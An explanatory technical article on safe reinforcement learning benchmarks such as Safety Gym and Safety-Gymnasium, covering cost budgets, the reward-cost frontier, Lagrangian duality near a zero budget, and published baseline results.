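# Reward and cost trade-offs on safe reinforcement learning benchmarks when the cost budget is near zero

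## What the benchmarks measure and what a cost budget means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep unwanted events, such as collisions, rare or absent. Researchers compare methods for this on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of simulated tasks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI presented one of the most widely used, Safety Gym, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Ji, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University built its successor, which they describe in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). In both, a simulated robot earns reward for a task such as reaching a goal, and separately incurs a cost for events such as driving through a danger zone. The designer sets a budget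 for that cost. A smaller budget may force the agent to give up reward, and with a budget of zero, it must do its task without any unsafe events.

### The objective

An episode is one run of the simulation from a fresh start to a cut-off, which is 1,000 time steps in most of these tasks. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a neural network that turns what the agent observes at each step into probabilities of actions. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode. The cost is a signal separate from reward that also adds up over the episode. In most of these tasks, it is 1 for each step with an unsafe event and 0 otherwise.

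The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP: a sequential decision problem with limits on expected cost. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost per episode, and d for the cost budget. The problem is then:

maximise R(π) over all policies π with C(π) ≤ d.

Papers also call d the cost limit or the cost threshold.

C(π) is the expected cost, averaged over all the episodes that the policy might produce, so the constraint limits the average and not the cost of any single episode. Suppose one policy incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth, while another incurs exactly 25 every time. Both have an expected cost of 25, so both meet a budget of 25. At d = 0, however, practically every episode must end with no cost, because costs cannot be negative and so cannot cancel out.

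Besides a limit on average cost, Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability that total cost exceeds some level, on the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, and on the cost in each state. In their experiments, they limited the average and combined every kind of unsafe event into one constraint. Some later papers, including one by Ji and colleagues, define the objective with discounting, which gives less weight to costs late in the episode. Discounting makes no difference when the budget is zero, because a sum of non-negative costs with positive weights is zero only if every cost is zero.

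Ray and colleagues object to subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unsafe event because nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to behave unsafely, and if it is too severe, the agent may fail to learn anything. With a budget, the designer specifies the level of safety and the algorithm sets the penalty.

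### Safety Gym

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels and must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and it has to learn to walk before it can do anything else.

Each robot can be assigned any of three tasks. In Goal it moves to a marked area, in Button it presses the highlighted button, and in Push it pushes a box into a marked area. Each time the robot succeeds, it gets a new target, until the episode ends.

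The robot must avoid five kinds of object. Hazards are circles on the floor with no physical substance, so the robot can drive through them, but it incurs cost while it is inside one. Vases are small loose blocks that it should not touch or move. Pillars are rigid obstacles, and gremlins are objects that move by themselves. The fifth kind, found in the Button task, is any button that isn't highlighted.

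Level 0 of each task has no unsafe elements and is used for debugging. Levels 1 and 2 have constraints, so three robots and three tasks give eighteen constrained environments. These two levels contain the following.

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hazards; one vase that carries no cost | More hazards, and vases that carry cost |
| Button | Hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons | More hazards and gremlins, wrong buttons |
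| Push | Hazards; one pillar that carries no cost | More hazards, and pillars that carry cost |

Names run these parts together, so that PointGoal1 is the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1.

The simulation randomises the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route and has to react to what it senses, mainly through a simulated lidar that gives the direction and distance of nearby objects. The reward is dense, with a small amount for each bit of progress and a bonus for success. The cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction, whatever its source, and 0 on all others.

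### One PointGoal episode, counted

Under the default settings in Safety Gym's source file *engine.py*, the program checks that the cost is zero at the start of a PointGoal1 run, so the robot never begins inside a hazard. The robot receives a reward of 1.0 for each unit of distance it moves closer to the goal, loses 1.0 for each unit it moves away, and receives another 1.0 for entering the goal area.

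Suppose the robot has to close 1.2 units of distance to enter the goal area. It earns 1.2 for the approach and 1 for arriving, 2.2 in all. If the straight path crosses a hazard and the robot spends 12 steps inside, its cost is 12. A new goal then appears elsewhere, the hazards stay where they are, and reward and cost keep accumulating. If each trip takes 100 steps on average, the robot reaches ten goals in a 1,000-step episode. If each trip earns 2.2 and five of them include a 12-step hazard crossing, the robot finishes with a return of 22 and a cost of 60.

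Driving around the hazards does not directly reduce the robot's reward, even though the robot moves away from the goal for part of the way. The formula on Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page gives the reward for a step as the previous distance to the goal minus the present one, times a constant. Over a whole leg, the intermediate distances cancel, so the total is the starting distance minus the final distance, times that constant. Every route to the same point on the edge of the goal area therefore gives the same total reward of 2.2.

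The cautious robot takes longer to reach each goal. If detours and slower steering lengthen the average leg from 100 steps to 125, it reaches eight goals instead of ten and ends with a return of 17.6 and a cost of zero. In this example, perfect safety reduces the return by 4.4, or about a fifth. These figures assume that the robot steers flawlessly, and trained agents usually give up far more return. A robot that never moves has a return of 0 and a cost of 0, so it meets every budget.

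An indicator cost, summed over an episode, roughly measures time spent in unsafe contact and only loosely counts incidents. Twelve steps at the rim of a hazard count the same as twelve at its centre, and one twelve-step stay counts the same as twelve one-step touches. On PointGoal2, a robot that hits a vase while in a hazard incurs a cost of 1 for that step, not 2. A robot that crosses a hazard at double speed incurs half the cost, because it spends half as many steps inside.

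### Where the budget of 25 comes from

The Safety Gym environments supply a cost signal but no budget. Ray and colleagues regard the budget as a choice for the system's human designer. For their own experiments they set it to d = 25, which permits an unsafe event on 2.5% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode. They list this value with other hyperparameters, such as batch sizes and network widths, and give no reason for it there.

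They apply the same rate to training. They measure how much unsafe behaviour the learning process involved by the average cost per step over all of training. If this average is no higher than 0.025, training episodes stayed within the budget on average. An algorithm can therefore score well on its final policy but badly on this second measure if its agents behaved unsafely for a long time before they learned safer behaviour.

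Ji and colleagues kept the cost budget of 25 for the comparisons in their 2023 benchmark, and CRAX, a suite from 2026, still uses it as the line between safe and unsafe. A shared budget makes papers easier to compare, but it is much stricter on some tasks than on others. In the Safety-Gymnasium results, an agent that learns from reward alone incurs about 1.9 times the budget on PointGoal1, 16 times on CarButton1 and nearly 37 times on a running task with a speed limit. Meeting the budget therefore means cutting the cost by about half on PointGoal1 and by 97% on the running task. Given this variation, it makes sense to call a budget tight if it is at or near zero, or if it is far below the cost of an agent trained on reward alone. By the second criterion, 25 is already tight on some tasks.

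Ray and colleagues defend hard limits in general by arguing that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, beyond which lowering the measured quantity no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for something like a noise limit. It is much harder to see why 25 steps in a danger zone should be as good as none, and they do not claim that 25 is a saturation point.

The position of the line also matters for the way they rank agents. Any agent that breaks the constraint counts as strictly worse than any agent that satisfies it. Taken literally, an agent with a return of 20 and a cost of 26 ranks below a robot that stands still for the whole episode. (When they average over many environments they are more lenient and accept violations within noise of zero.)

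### Safety-Gymnasium and newer suites

Safety-Gymnasium keeps Safety Gym's design but replaces its underlying software, which depended on a library that its developers stopped supporting after 2021. Ji and colleagues also added robots (a racing car and a four-legged Ant), tasks with several agents, tasks with camera input, and SafePO, a library of 16 safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Level 1 of the Goal task has eight hazards and one vase that carries no cost, while level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases that carry a cost. The area where the simulation places objects also grows from 3 by 3 units to 4 by 4, so the density of objects that carry a cost increases by less than their number does.

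Two of the new task types, Circle and Velocity, recur in the research on tight budgets. In Circle, the robot earns the most by moving along a circle, but walls that it can pass through cut off part of the circle, and crossing one from the inside to the outside incurs cost. The best safe path leaves the circle and runs straight along the walls. In Velocity, simulated bodies such as HalfCheetah, Hopper and Humanoid earn more reward the faster they move, subject to a speed limit. Reward and cost both depend on speed, so they conflict directly. There are no randomly placed objects, and the agent can avoid cost simply by staying below the limit.

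The two suites may not count cost in exactly the same way. For Velocity, Ji and colleagues' paper defines cost as the magnitude of the agent's velocity, but Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page gives a cost of 1 for each step above the speed threshold and 0 otherwise. The published figures fit the second rule. HalfCheetah episodes end after 1,000 steps, according to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page, so the total cost under that rule can be at most 1,000, and the reward-only agent's average is about 919.

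It is less clear whether costs on navigation tasks are comparable between the two suites. Goal episodes last 1,000 steps in both. At level 2, the documentation lists separate costs for hazards and for the contact and velocity of vases, but it doesn't specify whether a step that triggers two of them adds 1 or 2 to the total. A cost of 25 in one suite may therefore not equal a cost of 25 in the other. At level 1 only hazards carry a cost, so there is little ambiguity.

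Newer suites change other parts of the set-up. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) has six tasks built on the video game Doom. The agent sees only camera images, and the cost reflects severity, so a longer fall costs more than a short one. Each task has its own default budget and is designed so that an agent can always avoid cost. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole training loop on graphics processors, which makes training up to 200 times faster than on comparable older suites and allows many more repeated runs. In certain *CRAX* hazards, the cost also grows with how deep the robot enters.

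### Two families of algorithms

Most experiments on these benchmarks involve one of two approaches. One is the Lagrangian approach, which penalises cost by training the agent to maximise R(π) − λ(C(π) − d). The weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under, but never below zero. OpenAI, in *Safety Gym* (2019), compares this to a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision, and the fine rises until the collision rate is acceptable. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add this multiplier to Proximal Policy Optimization and Trust Region Policy Optimization, two standard algorithms that change the policy only a little at each update.

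Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, searches at each update for the best policy that meets the budget within a trust region, a small neighbourhood of the current policy where its estimates of return and cost should still roughly hold. It does not carry a multiplier over from one update to the next. CPO cannot find the best policy exactly for a large neural network, so it uses approximations, and Ray and colleagues blame these for its failure to keep within the budget on nearly all of their environments. They tested CPO without the learned failure predictor that accompanied it in 2017, so this was not quite the original method. Achiam was an author of both papers, so a careless test by a rival does not explain the failure.

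## How the best attainable reward depends on the budget

An agent that earns little under a tight budget may have trained badly, or the task may offer nothing better at that level of safety. To tell these two apart, one needs to know the best that any agent could do. For each budget d, let J*(d) be the highest expected return that any policy can reach while keeping its expected cost within d:

J*(d) = max R(π) over all policies π with C(π) ≤ d.

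The optimal frontier is the best attainable reward plotted against the budget d. It depends on the robot, the layouts, the reward and the cost, but not on the training algorithm. Researchers can rarely compute it for tasks with continuous states and actions, so they plot the return and cost of the agents they managed to train. This measured trade-off curve may lie well below the frontier.

J*(d) never falls as d rises, because every policy that meets a budget of 5 also meets a budget of 10.

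### Three routes to a goal

Suppose that a robot has three options in each episode.

| Option | Return | Chance of entering a hazard | Steps inside, if it enters | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Long route | 6 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Short route | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |

With a budget of 25, the robot takes the short route. The budget does not affect its choice, because even a robot that ignores cost incurs only 10. With a budget of 0.2, the long route is the best option. For budgets in between, the robot can choose at random at the start of each episode. If the budget is 5, it takes the short route in about 49% of episodes and the long route in the rest, for an average return of 7.96. If the budget is 0.1, it takes the long route with probability one half and otherwise stays where it is, for an expected cost of 0.1 and an average return of 3. With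 a budget of 0, it has to stand still in every episode.

| Budget d | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best return J*(d) | 0 | 0.3 | 3 | 6 | 6.33 | 7.96 | 10 | 10 |

The frontier is piecewise linear, with a slope of 6/0.2 = 30 up to a budget of 0.2, 4/9.8 (about 0.41) from there to 10, and zero after that. Cutting the budget from 25 to 10 does not reduce the robot's return. Cutting it from 10 to 0.2 removes 98% of the remaining cost and 40% of the maximum return, and cutting it from 0.2 to zero removes the other 60%.

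### Why the frontier is concave

The coin toss works for any two policies. If one has return R₁ and cost C₁ and the other has return R₂ and cost C₂, a robot that follows the first in a fraction w of episodes has an expected return of wR₁ + (1 − w)R₂ and an expected cost of wC₁ + (1 − w)C₂. Varying w gives every point on the straight line between the two policies. The frontier must lie on or above all such lines, so it is concave. Because it also rises with the budget, its slope stays the same or gets steeper as the budget shrinks towards zero.

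Paternain, Chamon and colleagues prove this for continuous states and actions with discounted rewards in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019). The proof uses a policy's occupancy measure, which records how much discounted time the policy spends in each state taking each action. Return and cost are both weighted sums over this measure. Averaging the occupancy measures of two policies gives the occupancy measure of a third policy, which picks actions in each state in the proportions given by the average. The robot therefore doesn't have to toss a coin and remember the result.

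For the robot with a budget of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this third policy leaves the starting point with a probability of only about 1% at each step, because a robot that stands still spends far more time there than one that leaves at once. Its average discounted reward and cost match those of the coin toss. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) has a version of this construction for fixed-length episodes, which keeps a separate record for each time step and so fits Safety Gym more closely.

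The frontier's concavity depends on allowing randomised policies. For a similar convexity result in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) assume a policy class that contains all randomised policies, and they leave deterministic classes to future work. If the robot had to always choose the same one of its three options, the frontier would be a step function, and a budget of 0.1 would allow no more reward than a budget of 0.

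Random layouts in the benchmarks can partly replace randomness in the policy. A robot that senses its surroundings can set off when its path is clear and stay still when hazards surround it. Even a deterministic policy can therefore use its budget on the layouts where each unit of cost yields the most return. This also shows why the first units of budget raise the return the most.

The theory assumes a broader set of policies than the neural networks in these experiments can represent. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses the default policy from the SafePO library, in which the network outputs one preferred action and the program adds Gaussian noise with the same spread in every state. If such a policy sometimes drives off at full speed and sometimes stays put in the same state, it must also sometimes choose speeds in between. Paternain and colleagues concede that most policy networks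 in the literature do not meet their assumptions for this reason. The best reward a given network can attain at each budget may therefore be lower than J*(d), and it need not be a concave function of the budget.

### The slope is the Lagrange multiplier

For any Lagrange multiplier λ of zero or more,

J*(d) ≤ max over π of [R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)].

A policy within the budget has C(π) − d ≤ 0, so the penalty term never lowers its score. The highest score at each λ is therefore an upper limit on J*(d), the best return within the budget. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these limits, and the duality gap is the difference between that lowest limit and J*(d).

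For the robot with d = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.1λ plus the highest of three scores: 0 for standing still, 6 − 0.2λ for the long route and 10 − 10λ for the short one. At λ = 10 the long route scores highest, and the limit is 4 + 1 = 5. At λ = 50 standing still scores highest, and the limit is 0 + 5 = 5. The limit is lowest at λ = 30, where it equals 3. This is exactly J*(0.1), so there is no gap, and the best multiplier is the slope of the frontier at that budget.

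This holds more generally because each λ corresponds to a straight line of slope λ that lies on or above the whole frontier. The best λ for a budget d is the slope of the line that touches the frontier at d. It measures how much return rises per unit of additional expected cost near d. Allowing a further 0.01 of expected cost raises return by 0.3 at a budget of 0.1, but by about 0.004 at a budget of 5.

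The robot always takes the long route when the penalty is between 0.41 and 30, and always stands still when it is above 30. At exactly 30 the two options have the same penalised score, so maximising that score doesn't favour choosing each with probability one half, as a budget of 0.1 requires. Paternain and colleagues conclude that budgets and penalties trace the same frontier, which is right in the sense that every point on the frontier is a best choice for some penalty. But all the points on a straight segment are best for the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't determine which one the agent reaches.

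### When standing still is the right answer

In the three-route example, every useful option carries some risk, so J*(0) is 0. Doing nothing is optimal at zero budget, and a better algorithm would not earn more reward. Getting the robot to move requires accepting a positive budget or changing the task.

Adding a fourth option, a detour with a return of 4 and no risk, raises J*(0) to 4. A budget of 0.1 then allows a return of 5, so the slope near zero drops from 30 to 10. A robot that stands still under a zero budget now falls 4 short of the best attainable return, and its training is at fault.

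Paternain and colleagues ran a small experiment of this second kind. An agent on a grid earns 10 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step spent elsewhere. It can cross by a safe bridge or an unsafe one, and the shorter path uses the unsafe one. They required the agent to stay off the unsafe bridge with 99% probability, and it learned to take the safe bridge. When they solved exactly for the best policy at each penalty, the duality gap vanished. When they took a single approximate learning step instead, the gap closed more slowly. When they made the agent treat large blocks of the grid as one location, the gap grew. With the coarsest blocks, the agent never learned a successful policy, even though the safe bridge was still available.

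Wagner and colleagues construct an even smaller case in which training fails to find a safe and useful policy. From the first state, action *a* leads to a second state, which the agent must reach to earn reward. In the second state, *a* may incur a cost and *b* is safe. The best policy is *a* and then *b*, which incurs no cost. But an agent that starts out choosing at random incurs cost in the second state, and idealised CPO never makes the agent more likely to go there. If the initial policy picks *a* in the first state with probability 0.2, the agent's return never exceeds a fifth of the optimum.

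Whether any policy can meet a zero budget depends on the task. Hazards in the Goal tasks don't move and the robot starts outside them, so a careful policy should be able to reach many goals without cost. A budget of exactly zero is still strict, because incurring cost in even one of ten thousand random layouts violates it. The Button tasks are harder to judge because they contain gremlins, which Ray and colleagues describe as moving fast enough that the agent must stay out of their way. If a gremlin can run into a stationary robot, even standing still has a positive expected cost, and there may be no policy that meets a zero budget. In HASARD, an agent can always avoid cost, so a zero budget can be met.

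Measured results can answer part of the question. If an agent has a return of 6 and a cost of 0.2, then J*(0.2) is at least 6, leaving aside sampling error. If standing still has a return of 0 and a cost of 0, a coin toss between that agent and standing still gives an average return of 3 at an average cost of 0.1, so J*(0.1) is at least 3. The same method shows only that J*(0) is at least 0, which standing still already achieves. However small a good agent's measured cost is, it cannot show that a good agent with no cost exists. Showing that requires knowledge of how the task works or a policy that can be proved safe.

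### What changes at a budget of exactly zero

Most theorems on the duality gap assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to stay strictly under the budget (C(π) < d). Paternain and colleagues need it for their main theorem. *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) also assumes it and credits the duality result to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

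At d = 0, the condition fails on every task whose costs cannot be negative, because no policy can have an expected cost below zero. Li and colleagues, for example, assume a known safe policy whose cost is at least zero and strictly less than the threshold, so the threshold must be positive. They also promise "zero constraint violation" throughout learning, but this means only that, with high probability, the expected cost of every policy the agent tries stays within a positive budget, so accidents can still happen.

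Room to spare matters because it limits how large the multiplier can be. Take any policy π₀ that is under budget by an amount s. If there is no duality gap, then J*(d) is at least R(π₀) + λs for the best multiplier λ, so

λ ≤ (J*(d) − R(π₀)) / s.

For the three-route robot with d = 0.1, standing still leaves s = 0.1, so the limit is 3/0.1 = 30, which is exact in this case. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) has a corresponding limit of 2/φ, where φ is the room to spare, and this limit grows without bound as φ shrinks to zero.

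The frontier remains concave down to a budget of zero, because the coin-toss argument does not rely on Slater's condition. Much of the rest of the analysis also holds if the task has finitely many states and actions. Finding the best policy is then a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum over occupancy measures subject to linear constraints. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes that strong duality, meaning there is no duality gap, holds for any feasible linear program. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) states explicitly that this does not depend on Slater's condition.

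In the three-route robot example, the upper limit on return at d = 0 is the largest of 0, 6 − 0.2λ and 10 − 10λ. For every λ of 30 or more, this limit equals J*(0) = 0, so there is no gap and every such λ is a correct multiplier. The theory therefore no longer gives a reason to stop raising the penalty, which matters for training methods that keep raising it while any cost remains. In a finite problem, the frontier consists of finitely many straight segments, so its slope at zero is finite. Some finite penalty is therefore always enough to make a zero-cost policy the best choice, but nobody knows how large it is before solving the problem.

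With continuous actions, there may be no finite penalty that brings the expected cost to zero. Suppose a robot can choose how boldly to act, and a return of r comes with an expected cost of r². The best attainable return under a budget d is then J*(d) = √d. The slope of this frontier is 0.5 at a budget of 1, 5 at 0.01 and 50 at 0.0001, and it grows without limit as the budget approaches zero. Under a penalty λ, the robot does best with a return of 1/(2λ), which has an expected cost of 1/(4λ²). A penalty of 30 therefore leaves a cost of about 0.0003. The cost approaches zero as the penalty grows, but it stays positive for every finite penalty.

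A true gap is also possible if the robot can keep refining its behaviour indefinitely. Suppose it can inspect the path as often as it likes before setting off, without losing reward, and each inspection halves the risk. Its best return is then 6 at any positive budget and 0 at a budget of zero. No penalty gives an upper limit below 6, so the gap at zero is 6. A fixed episode length excludes this case, but the example illustrates why Altman, in work on tasks with countably infinitely many states, rules out a gap only under appropriate conditions.

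A more practical concern for the benchmarks is that neural networks only approximate the ideal policies. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can approximate every policy to within an error ε, the resulting loss is proportional to ε, which they describe as almost negligible. But the loss also depends on the multiplier of a stricter problem, whose budget is lower by Bε/(1 − γ), where B is the largest cost per step and γ is the discount factor. With B = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the budget drops by 1. If the original budget was below 1, the stricter problem requires a negative cost, which is impossible. Its multiplier is then infinite, and the theorem gives no guarantee. At d = 0, this happens for every ε above zero, however small.

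### Expected cost and the chance of a violation

A budget limits expected cost, but a designer may care more about how often anything goes wrong at all. Call an episode with any cost above zero a violating episode. Let p be the share of violating episodes and m their mean cost. Then

E[C] = p × m,

where C is now the total cost of a single episode. The short route has p = 0.5 and m = 20, which gives 10. The long route has p = 0.01 and the same m, which gives 0.2.

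If each unsafe step costs 1, a violating episode costs at least 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability of a violation is at most the expected cost, P(C ≥ 1) ≤ E[C]. A budget of 0.01 therefore caps the chance of a violation at 1%. A budget of 25 permits a violation in every episode, as long as the robot averages no more than 25 unsafe steps per episode. In general, if violating episodes cost m on average, a budget of d permits violations in at most a fraction d/m of episodes, or in all of them if d/m exceeds 1.

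| Budget d | m = 1 | m = 20 | m = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 1 | 100% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 1% | 0.08% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.05% | 0.004% |

When the cost budget is zero, limiting expected cost is equivalent to limiting the chance of a violation. Wagner and colleagues can therefore replace the requirement that the agent never enter an unsafe state with the requirement that its expected cost be zero, which existing algorithms can handle.

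When the budget is just above zero, limiting the probability of a violation and limiting expected cost can allow very different returns. Suppose a designer accepts violations in at most 1% of episodes. If she limits the probability directly, the three-route robot may take the long route and earn 6. If she can limit only expected cost and doesn't know m, the number of steps a violation lasts, she needs a budget of 0.01 to guarantee the 1% limit, and the best return is 0.3. She could instead observe that violations on the long route last 20 steps and set the budget to 0.2. But m depends on the policy and can change during training. Under a budget of 0.2, an agent could switch to a route that clips the edge of a hazard for one step in 20% of episodes.

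The inequality also needs care when costs reflect severity, as in HASARD and for certain hazards in CRAX. If every episode contains one scrape with a cost of 0.1, the expected cost is 0.1 even though 100% of episodes contain a violation.

Discounting weakens the link in a similar way. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe step at time 500 adds less than 0.007 to the discounted cost. An agent could take one such step in every episode and still meet a discounted budget of 0.01.

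## Measured trade-offs at positive budgets

Each point on a measured trade-off curve is a trained agent's average return and average cost over a set of episodes. To draw a curve, researchers need points with different balances of return and cost. They can train a separate agent at each of several budgets or fixed penalties, or train a single policy that takes the budget as an input. The baseline results for Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium use a single budget of 25, so they give one point per algorithm and task, and later work adds a few more.

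### Three ways to obtain a curve

Training a separate agent at each budget is the most direct way to measure the trade-off. The results show how an algorithm performs when a designer sets a particular safety level. An agent can miss its budget in either direction, so its return should be plotted against the cost it actually incurred. If an agent trained at d = 10 incurs a cost of 18, its return shows what is possible at a cost of 18.

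This approach requires a lot of training. Ray and colleagues trained each Point and Car agent for 10 million steps and each Doggo agent for 100 million. They ran each configuration with three random seeds, which are starting values for the program's random choices. Across 18 environments, one algorithm at one budget takes 2.16 billion steps, and each additional budget would require another 2.16 billion.

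With a fixed penalty, the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ stays constant throughout training. Each run is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. But the cost that each penalty will produce is hard to predict, and a sweep of penalties can leave large gaps in the curve. For the three-route robot, penalties of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 would produce only two agents, one with a cost of 10 and one with a cost of 0.2.

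A budget-conditioned policy receives the budget as an extra input alongside its sensor readings. During training, the program varies this input from episode to episode and adjusts the objective to match. A researcher can then set the input to 50, 25 or 10 without retraining and record what the agent does at each setting, so one training run yields a whole trade-off curve.

But all the points on such a curve come from one network. If return is low at a budget of 5, the cause may be that training rarely included budgets that low. The network may also respond only weakly to the budget it is given, and it has to extrapolate at budgets below any it has trained on. Offline training, where the policy learns only from recorded episodes, has the same difficulty. If few of those episodes combine low cost with a useful return, the policy has little to learn from at tight budgets.

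All three approaches give only a lower limit on the optimal frontier.

### The 2019 Safety Gym baselines

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 constrained environments with a cost budget of d = 25. To average over tasks with different scales, they divided each agent's return by that of PPO, which ignores cost. They measured violation as the agent's cost above the budget, divided by PPO's cost above the budget. If PPO has a cost of 125, for example, an agent with a cost of 75 has a violation of 0.5, and any agent with a cost at or below 25 has a violation of 0.

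| Algorithm | Return, all 18 | Violation, all 18 | Return, level 1 | Return, level 2 | Return, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.127 | 1.061 | 0.688 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.354 | 0.126 | 0.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.509 | 0.153 | 0.054 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.946 | 0.621 | 0.552 |

The two Lagrangian methods nearly met the budget, but their returns were only a quarter to a third of PPO's. CPO kept 78% of PPO's return but also 59% of PPO's excess cost.

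CPO exceeds the budget, so it loses if any agent over budget ranks below any agent within it. It looks better when judged on the trade-off between return and violation. Using the PPO policy in about 59% of episodes and the TRPO-Lagrangian policy in the rest would give a return of about 0.72 with a violation no higher than CPO's, and CPO's return of 0.784 is slightly better. These figures are averages over 18 environments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that CPO mostly reached a different point on a similar trade-off.

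Under the budget of 25, TRPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 0.509 to 0.153 at level 2, and PPO-Lagrangian's fell from 0.354 to 0.126. These scores are relative to PPO's return on the same tasks, so they would not show a drop shared by all agents, and unconstrained TRPO's score hardly changed. Unconstrained agents incur higher costs at level 2, where hazards are denser, so the same budget is tighter there. Level 2 may also be harder to learn, as well as harder to do safely, so it is unclear from these scores how much of the lost return a perfect agent would also have lost.

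On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian earned no return and TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 5% of unconstrained PPO's return, even with ten times as many training steps as on the other robots. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk and complete tasks, so the robot is not too hard to control. Ray and colleagues conclude that the constrained algorithms struggle to learn safe locomotion.

Unconstrained TRPO earned 1.436 times as much return as PPO on the six Point tasks, so PPO's return is not an upper limit. TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.565 on these tasks and PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.348, but the gap is much smaller when each is compared with its own unconstrained version. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 39% of TRPO's return, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 35% of PPO's. Most of the difference in scores therefore probably comes from the underlying algorithms rather than from how well each method handles the constraint. Ray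 and colleagues tuned their settings by hand and warn against treating the results as the best these algorithms can do.

### The same budget across more tasks

Ji and colleagues tested eight safe algorithms on 26 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, again with a budget of 25. Nine of these tasks have the same robot, goal and level as the nine level 1 tasks in Safety Gym. Averaged over those nine, return relative to PPO was 0.30 for PPO-Lagrangian, 0.52 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.62 for CPO. The figures for the Lagrangian methods are close to the 2019 ones, even though the software changed and Ji and colleagues adjusted the Point and Car robots to reduce shaking. CPO had a lower return than in 2019 but was much safer. Its average cost was just under the budget, although it exceeded the budget on five of the nine tasks.

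The full set includes the Ant and Racecar robots and two more task types. The table below averages the published scores by task type. Each average covers five robots for the first four types and six simulated bodies for Velocity. Return is relative to PPO, and cost is a multiple of the budget.

| Task type | PPO cost | PPO-Lag. return | PPO-Lag. cost | TRPO-Lag. return | TRPO-Lag. cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
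| Goal | 2.5 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Push | 3.0 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Button | 9.6 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 1.47 |
| Circle | 16.5 | 0.81 | 1.33 | 1.10 | 1.74 |
| Velocity | 29.7 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.98 |

Budget tightness alone does not determine how much return is lost. Relative to PPO's cost, the budget is tightest on Velocity and loosest on Goal, yet PPO-Lagrangian kept 55% of PPO's return on Velocity and only 29% on Goal. On Circle it kept 81%, although it exceeded the budget by a third on average. The overrun doesn't explain the high return, since the Car, Doggo and Point robots all stayed within budget on Circle and kept between 77% and 86%.

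A possible reason is that in Circle and Velocity, one simple change of behaviour avoids cost and still earns a good reward, while in Button the robot has to get past obstacles every time it earns a reward. The scores alone don't show whether a better agent could earn much more on Button at this budget.

Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian cuts cost by 98% on the Velocity tasks while losing only 45% of the reward. The agents ended at about half the permitted cost, so much of that cut was more than the budget required. On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.44 at a cost of 0.00, while TRPO-Lagrangian used the full budget of 25 and had a return of 0.43. The additional cost therefore brought no visible improvement in return on this task.

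Some of the scores relative to PPO are hard to interpret because PPO did badly. On PointPush1, the RCPO algorithm stayed within the budget and earned 5.3 times PPO's return. PPO had no budget to meet, so its return must have been far below the best it could have earned. PPO-Lagrangian's score of 0.98 on the same task therefore doesn't mean it kept 98% of the attainable return.

The choice of software library also makes a large difference. Ji and colleagues compared their implementations with older ones on ten tasks, using the same budget. These are the results for PointGoal1, with cost again as a multiple of the budget:

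| Algorithm | SafePO return, cost | Safety Starter Agents return, cost | RL-Safety-Algorithms return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.78, 1.10 | 0.81, 1.99 | 0.28, 2.05 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.72, 0.91 | 0.65, 0.94 | 0.33, 0.72 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.47, 1.50 | 0.66, 0.77 | not tested |

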